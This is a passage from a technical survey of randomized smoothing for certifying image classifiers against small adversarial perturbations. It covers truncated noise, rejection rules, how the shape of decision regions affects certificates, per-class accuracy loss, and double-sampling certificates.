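For ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, full Gaussian noise gives 1.163. The table shows how little truncation costs.

| Share discarded, η | Lengths kept | Radius guaranteed by this bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 193.1 to 194.9 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 192.8 to 195.2 | 1.14 |
| 0.0001% | 192.3 to 195.7 | 1.163 |

This bound is pessimistic when the vote is very one-sided. If p_A is exactly 1, the base classifier must be correct throughout the shell, so at worst it is wrong everywhere else. With η = 0.1%, an attacker must move the picture by about 21 to push half of the noisy copies past the shell's outer edge. Ball noise with almost the same outer radius certifies a radius of 0.67 when p_A is 1.

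The difference comes from how much of the noise is close enough to an edge for a small shift to push it across. About 63% of draws from the ball are within σ/√d of the edge, compared with roughly 1 in 77,000 draws of the truncated noise. We can't prove from a finite sample that p_A is exactly 1, so the radius of 21 can't be certified in practice, but the comparison shows that bounded noise can still have a useful certificate.

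### Rejecting noisy pictures by a fixed rule

The truncation above depends on the length of the noise, so the shell moves with the input picture. A system might instead reject noisy pictures by a fixed rule, such as keeping only those the network labels with high confidence. The region of accepted pictures then stays fixed when an attacker changes the input.

Rejection also differs from processing a noisy picture before classifying it. Clipping brightness values to the range from 0 to 1 is harmless, because we can treat the clipping as part of the base classifier. We can't treat rescaling the noise to length σ√d the same way, because it requires the noise vector itself, which nobody can recover from the noisy picture without knowing the original.

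*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyses what a fixed rejection rule does to the certificate. Suppose a system rejects nine noisy copies out of ten, and one label gets 90% of the votes from the rest. Only 9% of the Gaussian noise is then both accepted and given that label, and the proof applies to this 9%. Putting p_A = 0.9 into the usual formula is not valid, because the 90% is a ratio whose denominator, the acceptance rate, also changes when the input moves.

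They prove that the usual certificate remains valid if the accepted region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of pictures with every brightness between 0 and 1 and a solid ball around a fixed point are both convex. Restricting Gaussian noise to a convex region leaves a density whose logarithm curves downwards as strongly as before, which is enough to preserve the comparison between the original and attacked pictures.

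Without convexity the formula can fail even in one dimension. In one of their examples, σ is 1, and the system labels noisy values below −1 "left" and those above 1 "right", and rejects the rest. At an input of −0.1, "left" gets 57.6% of the accepted votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the majority label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

The formula can fail even when the region is in one piece. In two dimensions with σ = 0.15, they find an L-shaped region and a classifier for which the formula certifies the original input at a distance of 0.01, but a shift of that size lowers the winning label's share from above 52.7% to below 49.9%.

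The error can be arbitrarily large. If we move the cut-offs in the one-dimensional example out to −10 and 10, the left label wins about 88% of the accepted votes at an input of −0.1. The formula then gives a radius of 1.19, but the winner still changes at zero. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for any share between one half and one, some fixed rule puts the boundary as close to the input as we like. We therefore can't certify any positive radius if we know only the shares among accepted copies and nothing about the region. The same is true for noise on the sphere, but here we can repair the certificate without changing the noise.

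Keeping the rejected copies in the denominator fixes this. If s_A is the probability that a noisy copy is accepted and gets the winning label, and s_B is the probability that it is accepted and gets the runner-up label, then the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)) is valid for any fixed acceptance rule. In the example with cut-offs at −1 and 1, the radius is 0.1, exactly the distance to the change of label. The calculation needs no extra runs of the network.

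Khilji and colleagues tested the problem on AuditVotes, a published defence that puts the shares among accepted copies into the usual formula. They used its CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and a filter that keeps noisy copies labelled with more than 90% confidence. On average, it kept about half of them. The table gives the share of test pictures with the correct label and a radius above 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set with the same classes.

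| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula with shares among accepted copies (not valid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Valid certificate for the same filtered classifier | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary smoothing without a filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

The failures also occur outside constructed examples. Among 128 pictures chosen without looking at the network's output, a search followed by fresh samples confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the radius given by the usual formula. The search could have missed others, and 128 pictures are too few to give a reliable failure rate for the whole data set.

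A region that isn't convex can still support a better certificate than the repair gives. A bound based on Rényi divergence applies directly to the shares among accepted copies if, wherever the input moves, the distribution of accepted copies varies no more in any direction than the original Gaussian noise. Khilji and colleagues built a filter that meets this condition and accepts two parallel bands, and tested it on 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-10.2, another newer test set. At a radius of 0.5, the Rényi bound certified 381 pictures with the correct label, the repair certified none, and ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 529.

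## How does the shape of the correctly classified region change the guarantee?

Suppose a base classifier labels 99% of a picture's noisy copies correctly. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16 wherever the other 1% lie. If the errors fill a half-space, the smoothed label changes at a distance of 1.16. But if the base classifier is correct inside a large ball centred on the picture and wrong outside it, the smoothed label of an ImageNet picture changes only at a distance of about 18, far beyond the certified radius.

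### A ball centred on the picture

The length of the noise is approximately normal, with mean σ√d and standard deviation σ/√2. Write the ball's radius as

T = σ√d + tσ/√2

so that p_A is about Φ(t). For p_A = 0.99, t is 2.33. At σ = 0.5, the surface of the ball then lies 0.82 beyond the middle of the shell.

An attacker moves the picture by δ. The squared distance from the centre of the ball to a noisy copy becomes ‖ε‖² + 2s‖δ‖ + ‖δ‖², where s is the component of the noise along δ. Since s averages zero, the typical distance is √(σ²d + ‖δ‖²). The smoothed label changes when half of the copies are outside the ball, which happens when this typical distance reaches T. Setting σ²d + ‖δ‖² equal to T² gives

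‖δ‖ = σ√(√2·t·√d + t²/2)

In high dimensions the first term under the root dominates, so this distance grows as d^(1/4). The certificate is tσ in every dimension.

The ball allows such a long shift because the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ. By Pythagoras, a shift of 1.16 moves the typical noisy ImageNet copy only 0.0035 further from the centre, far less than the margin of 0.82. The table compares the relevant distances at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99.

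| Data set | Nearest error of the base classifier | Distance at which the smoothed label changes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.8 | 4.9 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet | 194.8 | 17.9 | 1.16 |

For a half-space with the same p_A, all three distances would be 1.16. With the ball, smoothing makes the classifier less robust, and the certificate covers only a small part of the robustness that remains.

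Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for this ball in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. For any constant k > 0, some perturbation of length at most k√d changes the smoothed label once d is large enough. No certification method can therefore prove a radius proportional to √d for this region under Gaussian noise. A radius that grows as d^(1/4) is consistent with this limit.

### Why p_A cannot tell the regions apart

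The two regions lead to the same votes at the original picture but very different votes after a shift. For CIFAR-10's dimension, the winning label's share changes as follows.

| Length of the shift | Share, half-space | Share, ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| σ | 91% | 99.0% |
| 2.33σ | 50% | 98.8% |
| 5σ | 0.4% | 98% |
| 10σ | below 0.1% | 85% |
| 13.6σ | below 0.1% | 50% |

The certificate uses only the first row. It has to assume the half-space because p_A does not rule it out. This limitation comes from making the certificate work for any classifier. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, the certificate is a function of the vote probability alone.

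The formula is tight only in the sense that, beyond the certified radius, the label can change for some base classifier with the observed votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that this need not be the classifier we have.

The certified radius can be much smaller than the distance over which the label holds. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the base classifier gives the losing label between −0.61 and 0.61 and the winning label everywhere else. At zero, the winning label gets 54% of the votes and a certified radius of 0.1. But moving the input away from zero in either direction makes noisy samples less likely to land in the losing interval, so the winning label's share rises and the smoothed classifier's label never changes.

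A certificate can also be tight for a region that looks nothing like a half-space. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture sits at the tip of a cone of errors, which contains every direction within 87.6 degrees of some axis. About 1% of the noise falls in the cone, so p_A is 0.99. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie about 27.7 from the axis, and at that distance the cone's surface is 1.16 further along the axis than the tip. Moving the picture 1.16 along the axis therefore puts half of the copies in the cone, as it would for a flat boundary. The base classifier makes errors arbitrarily close to the picture, but whether the certificate is tight depends on the boundary's shape near the shell of noisy copies.

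When the correctly classified region is a ball, the guarantee is tighter for larger balls. Near the edge of the smoothed region, the certified radius is about a third of the true distance for the CIFAR-10 ball in the table of distances above. It is 99.7% of the true distance for a ball ten times as wide as the shell, because the surface of such a large ball is nearly flat over the region the noise reaches.

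Ettedgui and colleagues looked for loose certificates in CIFAR-10 networks smoothed with uniform noise from a solid ball. Where such a certificate is tight, the winning label's share must fall as the noise ball grows. They increased the ball's radius by 0.05 and found that the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified pictures. This suggests that those certificates are loose, but sampling error alone can make an estimated share rise about half the time when the true change is tiny. The test can also miss loose certificates, because more noise never raises the share if the correct region is a ball centred on the picture.

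### When the shell outgrows the region

The same calculation shows how smoothing can erase a class. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier assigns one of them to a ball of radius R. A picture at distance m from the centre has noisy copies at a typical distance of √(σ²d + m²). The class wins the vote only if this is less than R, so the smoothed classifier assigns it a smaller ball, of radius

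√(R² − σ²d)

When σ√d exceeds R, nothing is left. Even at the centre, most of the noise lands outside the ball.

Take R = 30 in CIFAR-10's dimension. The last column gives the certificate at the centre, which 100,000 copies limit to 3.81σ.

| σ | Radius of the shell | Radius of the smoothed region | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 26.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 22.2 | 20.2 | 1.52 |
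| 0.50 | 27.7 | 11.5 | 1.91 |
| 0.52 | 28.8 | 8.3 | 1.66 |
| 0.54 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 30.5 | No region | None |

This class has its largest certificate at σ = 0.50 and none at σ = 0.55. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) plots the same rise and fall in the certificate as σ increases, with a lower peak in higher dimensions when R is fixed. The certificate rises at first because an estimate of p_A can only get so close to 1. If p_A were known exactly, the certificate at the centre would start near R at tiny noise levels and only fall as σ increased.

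Their main theorem covers any bounded region, including one in several pieces. They enclose it in the smallest possible ball, of radius R. Enlarging a region can only increase its votes, so the smoothed region must fit inside the smoothed ball. With c classes, they prove that the region's enclosing ball shrinks if

σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1))

For two classes this becomes σ√(d − 1) > R, which says that the shell has outgrown the ball.

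The theorem is true but understates how much the ball shrinks. With two classes, it shrinks at every noise level. If a flat boundary touched the ball at a point on its surface, exactly half of that point's noisy copies would fall on the ball's side of the boundary. Only some of those fall inside the ball, so the point loses the majority vote and is assigned to the other class. By the time σ reaches the theorem's threshold, no input is assigned to the ball's class.

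Mohapatra and colleagues have a separate theorem for vanishing, which guarantees it once σ exceeds R√c/√d. For two classes and R = 1, they also computed the exact value. The sphere picture predicts 1/√d, which is closer:

| Dimension | Computed σ at which the class vanishes | Sphere picture | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.651 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| 30 | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.258 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.200 |

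The theorems are much looser with many classes. With c classes, a class might win with a share of only 1/c, so the proofs count a point as lost only when its share falls below that. But the share at the centre drops from one half to almost zero as the shell moves outwards by a few multiples of σ. For ImageNet's thousand classes, requiring a share below 1/1,000 instead of one half raises the vanishing noise level by only 0.6%, whereas the factor √c in the theorem raises it 22-fold.

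#### Regions that extend forever

Smoothing can shrink a class's region even when that region is unbounded. Suppose the class occupies a cone with half-angle θ. At distance a from the tip along the axis, the cone's half-width is a·tan θ, and the noise moves a point about σ√d sideways. Smoothing therefore moves the tip of the cone inward by about σ√d/tan θ. In CIFAR-10's dimension at σ = 0.5, the tip moves by 28 for a half-angle of 45 degrees and by 4.9 for 80 degrees. Even at 89 degrees, one degree short of a half-space, it moves by 0.5.

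Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the retreat is proportional to σ. For two classes, they also prove that every such cone narrower than a half-space retreats, and their lower bound on the rate is about 35% of the value given here. A flat boundary does not move, as *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also points out.

#### Are real regions bounded?

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, every image lies in a ball of radius √d/2 centred on uniform mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class confined to this ball can have no certificates once σ reaches 0.708, in any dimension. Treating the noise as lying on a sphere of radius σ√d lowers this threshold to 0.5, where the sphere and the ball have the same radius.

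Using σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled and certified 12% of their ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 3. For those pictures, the region with the correct label must extend well outside the set of possible pictures. It probably extends that far because the classifier was trained on noisy copies, most of which lie outside that set.

### Unequal accuracy across classes

If some classes occupy more compact regions than others, smoothing should lower their accuracy more. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on networks trained without noise. Without smoothing, accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes ranged from 78% to 96%. At σ = 0.12 it ranged from 0% to 100%, and at σ = 0.5 more than three-quarters of the classes were at 0% while one was at 98%. On ImageNet, the median class accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 52% at σ = 0.12 and 0% at σ = 0.5.

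We would expect this result if one class filled most of the space around the pictures and the others had bounded regions. However, the test measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show the shape of the regions. A network that has never seen heavy noise may give most noisy pictures the same label.

Training with noise helps a lot, but a large gap remains. The next table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained and smoothed at the same σ. Misclassified pictures count as having a radius of zero in the average over all pictures.

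| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius, correct pictures | Average certified radius, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

More noise increases the radius for correctly classified pictures, but fewer pictures are classified correctly. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives an overall accuracy of about 82% at σ = 0.12 and 18% at σ = 3. The radius also grows much more slowly than the noise, so its ratio to σ falls from 2.8 to 0.6.

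These results are consistent with the shrinking of compact classes but don't show that it causes the disparity. Cats score worst at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1, and a class that is already hard to recognise may lose more accuracy under noise for reasons unrelated to the size of its region. The disparity is a concern whatever its cause, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calls it a serious fairness issue that has to be dealt with before the method can be fully used in practice.

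#### Can training with noise fix the problem?

Training with noise pushes the boundary of a compact class outwards, which partly offsets the shrinking. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the two effects don't cancel in general, and that at high noise levels the expansion can go too far. In one of their examples, two equally common classes lie on a line. Every picture of class A sits at a single point. Nearly all of class B sits at a second point nearby, and the few remaining pictures of B lie far away on the other side of A. With enough noise, the two nearby groups blur together, and A is slightly more common there because a few of B's pictures are elsewhere. The best classifier for the noisy data then labels the whole neighbourhood A and misclassifies almost all of B.

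They also checked whether the usual training is too crude, since it estimates the average loss under noise by adding only one noise vector to each picture at a time. At σ = 0.5, the gap between the best and worst classes was 38 percentage points with one noise vector, 33 with 10 and 29 with 25, but 87 with 50, where the worst class scored 0%. They take this as a sign of a more fundamental problem with training on noise. The jump at 50 is odd, though, because using more vectors only makes the estimate of the same average more accurate. A failed training run could also explain the jump, and they report no repeated runs for this test.

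*Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is more favourable to training with noise. It proves that whether such training can help depends on a property of the data called the interference distance. Training with noise brings no benefit for some families of data with a large interference distance, but experiments suggest that real data have a small one, so it helps if σ is well chosen. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) finds that fewer classifiers can fit the training data once it includes noise, so the smoothed classifier becomes less expressive as it becomes more robust. But its accuracy on new pictures is also closer to its accuracy on the training set.

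Mohapatra and colleagues recommend avoiding large values of σ and adapting the training noise to the geometry of the data. Avoiding large σ limits the radius that can be certified, since a radius of 3 with 100,000 copies requires σ of at least 0.79. In their tests, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was already down to 42% at σ = 0.5 and fell to 21% at σ = 1. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) instead changes the training objective. It proves a bound on the smoothed classifier's error on its worst class, and adds a penalty based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of how often the smoothed classifier confuses each class with each other class.

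## Can noise nearer the centre, or a second measurement, certify more?

Gaussian noise puts almost every noisy copy about σ√d from the picture. Some researchers see this as a defect and have designed noise that should lie closer in. The rule for radial noise predicts that such noise certifies no more than Gaussian noise at a lower σ, and most of the experiments agree. A second measurement of the base classifier can certify more from the same noise. In practice, this works only when the noise has a much thicker shell than Gaussian noise does, and so far the thicker shell has reduced what can be certified by at least as much as the second measurement adds.

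### The thin shell as a defect

In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that noise should stay close to the original picture, because the base classifier is then more likely to label the noisy copies correctly. They see the thin shell as a key problem with Gaussian noise.

They express the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as a bound that holds for any noise. Let π₀ be the density of the original picture's noisy copies and π_δ the density of the attacked picture's copies. For any number λ ≥ 0, we can write π_δ as λπ₀ minus (λπ₀ − π_δ). Integrate both parts over the region where the base classifier gives the winning label. The first part gives λp_A. The second subtracts at most the integral of λπ₀ − π_δ over all the points where it is positive. Therefore

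share after the attack ≥ λp_A − ∫ max(λπ₀ − π_δ, 0)

The λ that maximises the right-hand side gives the best certificate. Zhang and colleagues call the first term accuracy and the second robustness. When λ = 1, the integral is the total variation distance between the two sets of copies.

For Gaussian noise, the best λ is the density ratio on the boundary of the worst-case half-space, and the bound becomes the usual certificate. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and a perturbation of length 1, the best λ is 14.2. The two terms are 14.05 and 13.42. Their difference is 0.63, so the bound guarantees the winning label 63% of the votes, the same as the half-space calculation.

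Good noise, on this view, stays close to the picture to keep p_A high, but has long tails so that the two sets of copies overlap. To pull the noise inwards, Zhang and colleagues multiply the Gaussian density by a power of the distance:

density ∝ ‖z‖^(−k) exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²)

The volume at distance r grows as r^(d−1), and the new factor cancels k of those powers. In an example with d = 100, they show that raising k reduces the average length of the noise while leaving its variance almost unchanged, whereas lowering σ reduces both. They conclude that adjusting k gives a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adjusting σ.

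### Is the new noise different from a Gaussian?

The probability density of the new noise's length is proportional to

r^(d−1−k) exp(−r²/2σ²)

This is exactly the density for the length of Gaussian noise in d − k dimensions. When k is well below d, the new noise therefore lies in another thin shell, with radius σ√(d−k) and standard deviation about 0.71σ. Substituting this radius into the rule for radial noise gives

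certified radius ≈ σ√(1 − k/d) Φ⁻¹(p_A)

So the new noise should certify the same radius as Gaussian noise at the lower level σ√(1 − k/d). This is an inference from the radial rule that Zhang and colleagues do not draw. We can check it using the slope of the log-density, which determines how quickly a small shift changes the density. For the new noise, the slope has size k/r + r/σ², which equals d/r at r = σ√(d−k). Gaussian noise whose shell has the same radius r also has slope d/r there.

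The table compares four kinds of noise for ImageNet. The last column assumes that p_A is 0.99.

| Noise | Radius of the shell | Standard deviation of the length | Predicted certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 194 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| k = 50,000, σ = 0.5 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.409 | 159 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| k = 50,000, σ = 0.612 | 194 | 0.43 | 1.16 |

The second and third rows show the problem with the argument for k. The new noise has a thicker shell than a Gaussian of the same radius, but extra thickness helps only when the shell is about as thin as σ/√d, and both shells are already hundreds of times thicker than that.

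### The measured gains

In their ℓ2 experiments, Zhang and colleagues set k to 500 for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. They also raised σ so that the new noise had the same average length as the Gaussian noise they compared it with, as in the last row of the table. The noise they tested was therefore as far from the picture on average as the Gaussian noise, and differed only in having a thicker shell, by 9% for CIFAR-10 and 22% for ImageNet.

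The radial rule predicts no gain from this change. The votes should hardly change either, because the noise's direction has the same distribution as before. Even if the base classifier responded only to the length of the noise, its vote shares would change by at most about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on ImageNet. An ordinary network should respond far less to such a small difference in length.

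But Zhang and colleagues measured a gain in certified accuracy of one to three percentage points at every ℓ2 radius they reported, using networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 46% at a radius of 0.5 and from 23% to 25% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 37% to 39% at 1.0 and from 19% to 21% at 2.0.

The radial rule doesn't explain these gains. They might come from how the certificate is calculated. The new noise has no closed formula, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the robustness term from 100,000 random draws and subtracted a margin for error. But this procedure alone doesn't seem to add much. With k = 100 on CIFAR-10, it gave the same accuracy as the Gaussian formula at seven of nine radii and one point more at the other two.

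The results for larger k are also puzzling. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was four points lower with k = 2,000 than with Gaussian noise, but at a radius of 2.0 it was two points higher. Raising the noise level typically has this effect, but here the average length of the noise was the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for these comparisons.

They also report gains against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, and against ℓ∞ attacks. The noise they used against those attacks favours some directions over others, so the radial rule does not apply to it.

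### Which noise is best against ℓ2 attacks?

Yang and colleagues, working at the same time, tested a family of noise distributions that includes the one above. They trained networks on each kind of noise at a range of levels, matching the mean squared length across distributions, and recorded the best certified accuracy at each radius. They also tried uniform noise in a ball and noise whose density falls as a power of the distance from the centre. On CIFAR-10, these radially symmetric distributions performed about as well as Gaussian noise, but none did better.

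This is closer to what the radial rule predicts. The experiment also tests each distribution more fairly, because each network was trained on the kind of noise used to test it.

Yang and colleagues also have a theorem about the best shape for noise. Take any noise density that is the same at z and −z, and consider the regions where it exceeds each possible value. If we reshape these regions while keeping their volumes fixed, the certified radius for a barely won vote is largest when every region is a Wulff crystal, the shape that minimises a physical crystal's surface energy for a given volume. The Wulff crystal is a ball for ℓ2 attacks and a cube for ℓ1 attacks.

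The theorem supports radially symmetric noise against ℓ2 attacks, but it doesn't favour the Gaussian over other noise of that kind. Two radially symmetric densities with different profiles usually have regions of different volumes, so the theorem doesn't compare them. It also applies only when the vote is close to a tie.

The shape of the noise can matter a great deal against attacks measured in norms other than ℓ2. At an ℓ1 radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, uniform noise in a cube certified 42% of the pictures, compared with 26% for Laplace noise, the previous best method. No similar gain has appeared for ℓ2, where the Gaussian already has the best shape.

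Yang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to all noise, even noise that changes from one input to the next. Suppose the noise still allows some classifier to distinguish any two pictures at least a distance D apart. Then, unless the vote is very one-sided, a certificate based only on vote shares can guarantee an ℓ2 radius of at most a constant times D, and the constant does not grow with the dimension. Gaussian noise reaches this limit, apart from the size of the constant. They suggest that one way around the limit is to measure more about the base classifier than its vote under a single kind of noise.

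### Taking a second vote

Double sampling randomized smoothing, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by measuring the base classifier under two kinds of noise:

1. Add the smoothing noise to 50,000 copies of the picture and estimate p_A, the winning label's share.
2. Add a second kind of noise to another 50,000 copies and estimate the same label's share, q_A.
3. Among all base classifiers consistent with both shares, find the one whose winning label does worst after the picture moves by a given distance.
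4. Find the largest distance at which that label still gets more than half of the votes.

The second noise only provides evidence. A vote under the first noise still determines the smoothed classifier's labels, so the procedure changes only the certificate.

A natural choice for the second noise is the first noise restricted to lengths below some limit T. The votes then show whether the errors lie mostly beyond T or are just as common closer in. In step 3, the worst base classifier again gives the winning label wherever the density ratio is below a threshold, but the threshold can differ inside and outside the ball of radius T. For Gaussian noise, this gives one flat boundary in each region, and the two boundaries are parallel.

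For Gaussian noise around an ImageNet picture, let T be the median length of the noise, so that half of the noisy copies lie inside the ball. Suppose we knew that p_A was exactly 0.75 and q_A exactly 1. All the errors would then lie outside the ball, where half of the copies get the wrong label. The usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.67σ. The second vote raises it to about 2.4σ, because nearly all the copies inside the ball still get the winning label after a short shift.

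Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, one extra vote is enough to find the exact distance at which the smoothed label changes if the second noise covers exactly the region of one class. All the copies made with that noise then get that class's label, so the class includes the whole region. If the region's share of the first noise equals the class's vote share, the class can't include anything else. The two votes are therefore enough to identify the region. But choosing such noise requires knowing the region in advance.

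### Why the second vote needs a thick shell

The Gaussian example depends on a very unusual classifier. For an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.5, it would have to be always right when the noise is shorter than 194.0 and wrong half the time when it is longer, which requires detecting tiny differences in length. An ordinary network should have nearly the same error rate on both sides of T, so p_A and q_A should be almost equal. They would also be almost equal in the worst case, where the errors fill a half-space, so the second vote can't rule that case out.

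Li and colleagues avoid this by using noise from Zhang and colleagues' family with a much more extreme exponent. They write the extra factor in the density as ‖ε‖^(−2k) and choose k close to d/2. They also raise the σ inside the exponential to keep the mean squared length at σ²d. The length then has the same distribution, apart from its scale, as that of Gaussian noise in only d − 2k dimensions.

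In their experiments, d − 2k is 24 for MNIST, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, 90% of this noise has a length between about 113 and 270, compared with 193.4 to 194.6 for Gaussian noise. A network can easily be more accurate on noise of length 113 than on noise of length 270, so a vote restricted to shorter noise now gives useful information.

#### The theorem

Their main theorem assumes that the base classifier has no errors within distance T of the picture, except possibly on a set of zero volume. T is the length below which a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise falls, so in high dimensions it is close to σ√d. Li and colleagues call this assumption concentration. If it holds, k is less than d/2 but within 15 of it, and d is large enough, double sampling certifies a radius of at least

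0.02σ√d

Unlike the usual certificate, this one grows with the size of the picture.

| Data set | d | Radius guaranteed by the theorem, if d is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.56σ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.1σ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 7.8σ |

The CIFAR-10 figure is modest, since a single vote with p_A = 0.87 under Gaussian noise already certifies 1.1σ. A single vote could not realistically certify the ImageNet figure, because that would require an error rate of about 4 in 10^15.

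The growth with √d comes from the skewed distribution of the noise length. With d − 2k = 8, the median squared length is only about 92% of the mean, because a few very long draws raise the average. More than half of the noisy copies therefore start well inside a ball of radius σ√d. Moving the picture by r adds about r² to their squared distance from the ball's centre, so half of all the copies remain inside until r² reaches 8% of σ²d, when r is about 0.29σ√d.

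The same calculation gives a constant of at least about 0.15 for every k the theorem allows, so the theorem's 0.02 is very conservative. Under Gaussian noise, the median and mean of the squared length are almost equal, which is why a ball-shaped region gave a distance that grew only as d^(1/4).

#### Can sampling confirm the assumption?

Li and colleagues checked how an ImageNet network's accuracy varies with the length of the noise on 100 test images. For many of them, the network was nearly always right until the noise reached roughly the length of typical Gaussian noise. This makes the assumption plausible as an approximation, but the theorem requires the network to be right essentially everywhere inside the ball.

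No finite sample can establish that. Suppose all 50,000 copies under the truncated noise get the winning label. At the confidence level Li and colleagues use, up to 0.015% of this noise could still get another label. Those errors could fill the part of a half-space that lies inside the ball, where the half-space's boundary is at most about 3.6σ from the picture. If the rest of the half-space also got another label, moving the picture to that boundary would put half of the noisy copies in the half-space. Unless the first vote rules out such a half-space, the certificate can't exceed about 3.6σ, which is less than half of the 7.8σ in the theorem.

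Their simulations show the same effect. Once they allow for sampling error, the growth with √d quickly fades. Two votes still certify more than one does, and the gap widens with larger samples.

### How much did double sampling gain?

Li and colleagues compared the two certificates on the same networks with the same thick-shelled noise. The single-vote certificate used all 100,000 copies for p_A, so both methods had the same sampling budget. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they replaced the truncated noise with noise of the same family at 80% of the original level, which worked better on those datasets. The table shows certified accuracy for networks trained with added noise and no further robustness training.

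| Data set | Radius | One vote | Two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

The second vote also improved results for two stronger training methods. With the better of them on ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rose from 19.1% to 22.6%. The extra calculation takes about 3 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with around 200 seconds for the sampling that both certificates need.

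These comparisons show that the second vote is useful for this noise, but not that the noise is a good choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and a single vote, gives certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of their noise with two votes.

#### The reproduction

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times, but lacked the computing power for ImageNet. They report CIFAR-10 results within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Their tables contain some larger differences, including one of 4.2 points, but confirm the overall pattern of gains from the second vote.

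They also tested double sampling with ordinary Gaussian noise, and it didn't help. The next table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Consistency training penalises a network for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same picture. SmoothMix trains the network on blends of pictures to reduce overconfidence.

| Training | Thick shell, one vote | Thick shell, two votes | Gaussian, one vote | Gaussian, two votes |
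|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise only | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.691 |

Gaussian noise with one vote gave the largest average radius for all three training methods. The radius was between 8% and 12% larger than with thick-shelled noise and two votes.

The second vote was useless with Gaussian noise because almost no noise from one shell lands in the other. Gupta and colleagues paired σ = 0.5 with σ = 0.4 for the second noise. In CIFAR-10's dimension, these shells have radii of 27.7 and 22.2, and the lengths of the noise vectors have standard deviations of only 0.35 and 0.28. The base classifier's labels in the second shell therefore give no information about its labels in the first. Double sampling also leaves only half as many copies for estimating p_A, which probably accounts for the slightly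 smaller certified radii.

When they varied k, double sampling beat the single vote only for k within 15 of d/2, the same range as in the theorem. In that range d − 2k is at most 30, so the length of the noise varies by at least 13%, and the lengths at two noise levels 20% apart overlap substantially.

### How thick should the shell be?

Shu and colleagues varied the thickness of the shell more systematically. They first changed the exponent in the Gaussian density from 2 to 1, 4 or 8, keeping the mean squared length fixed, and computed the certificates with double sampling. Under the radial rule, this change should make no difference.

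| Exponent | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 21.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 38.0% | 21.5% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
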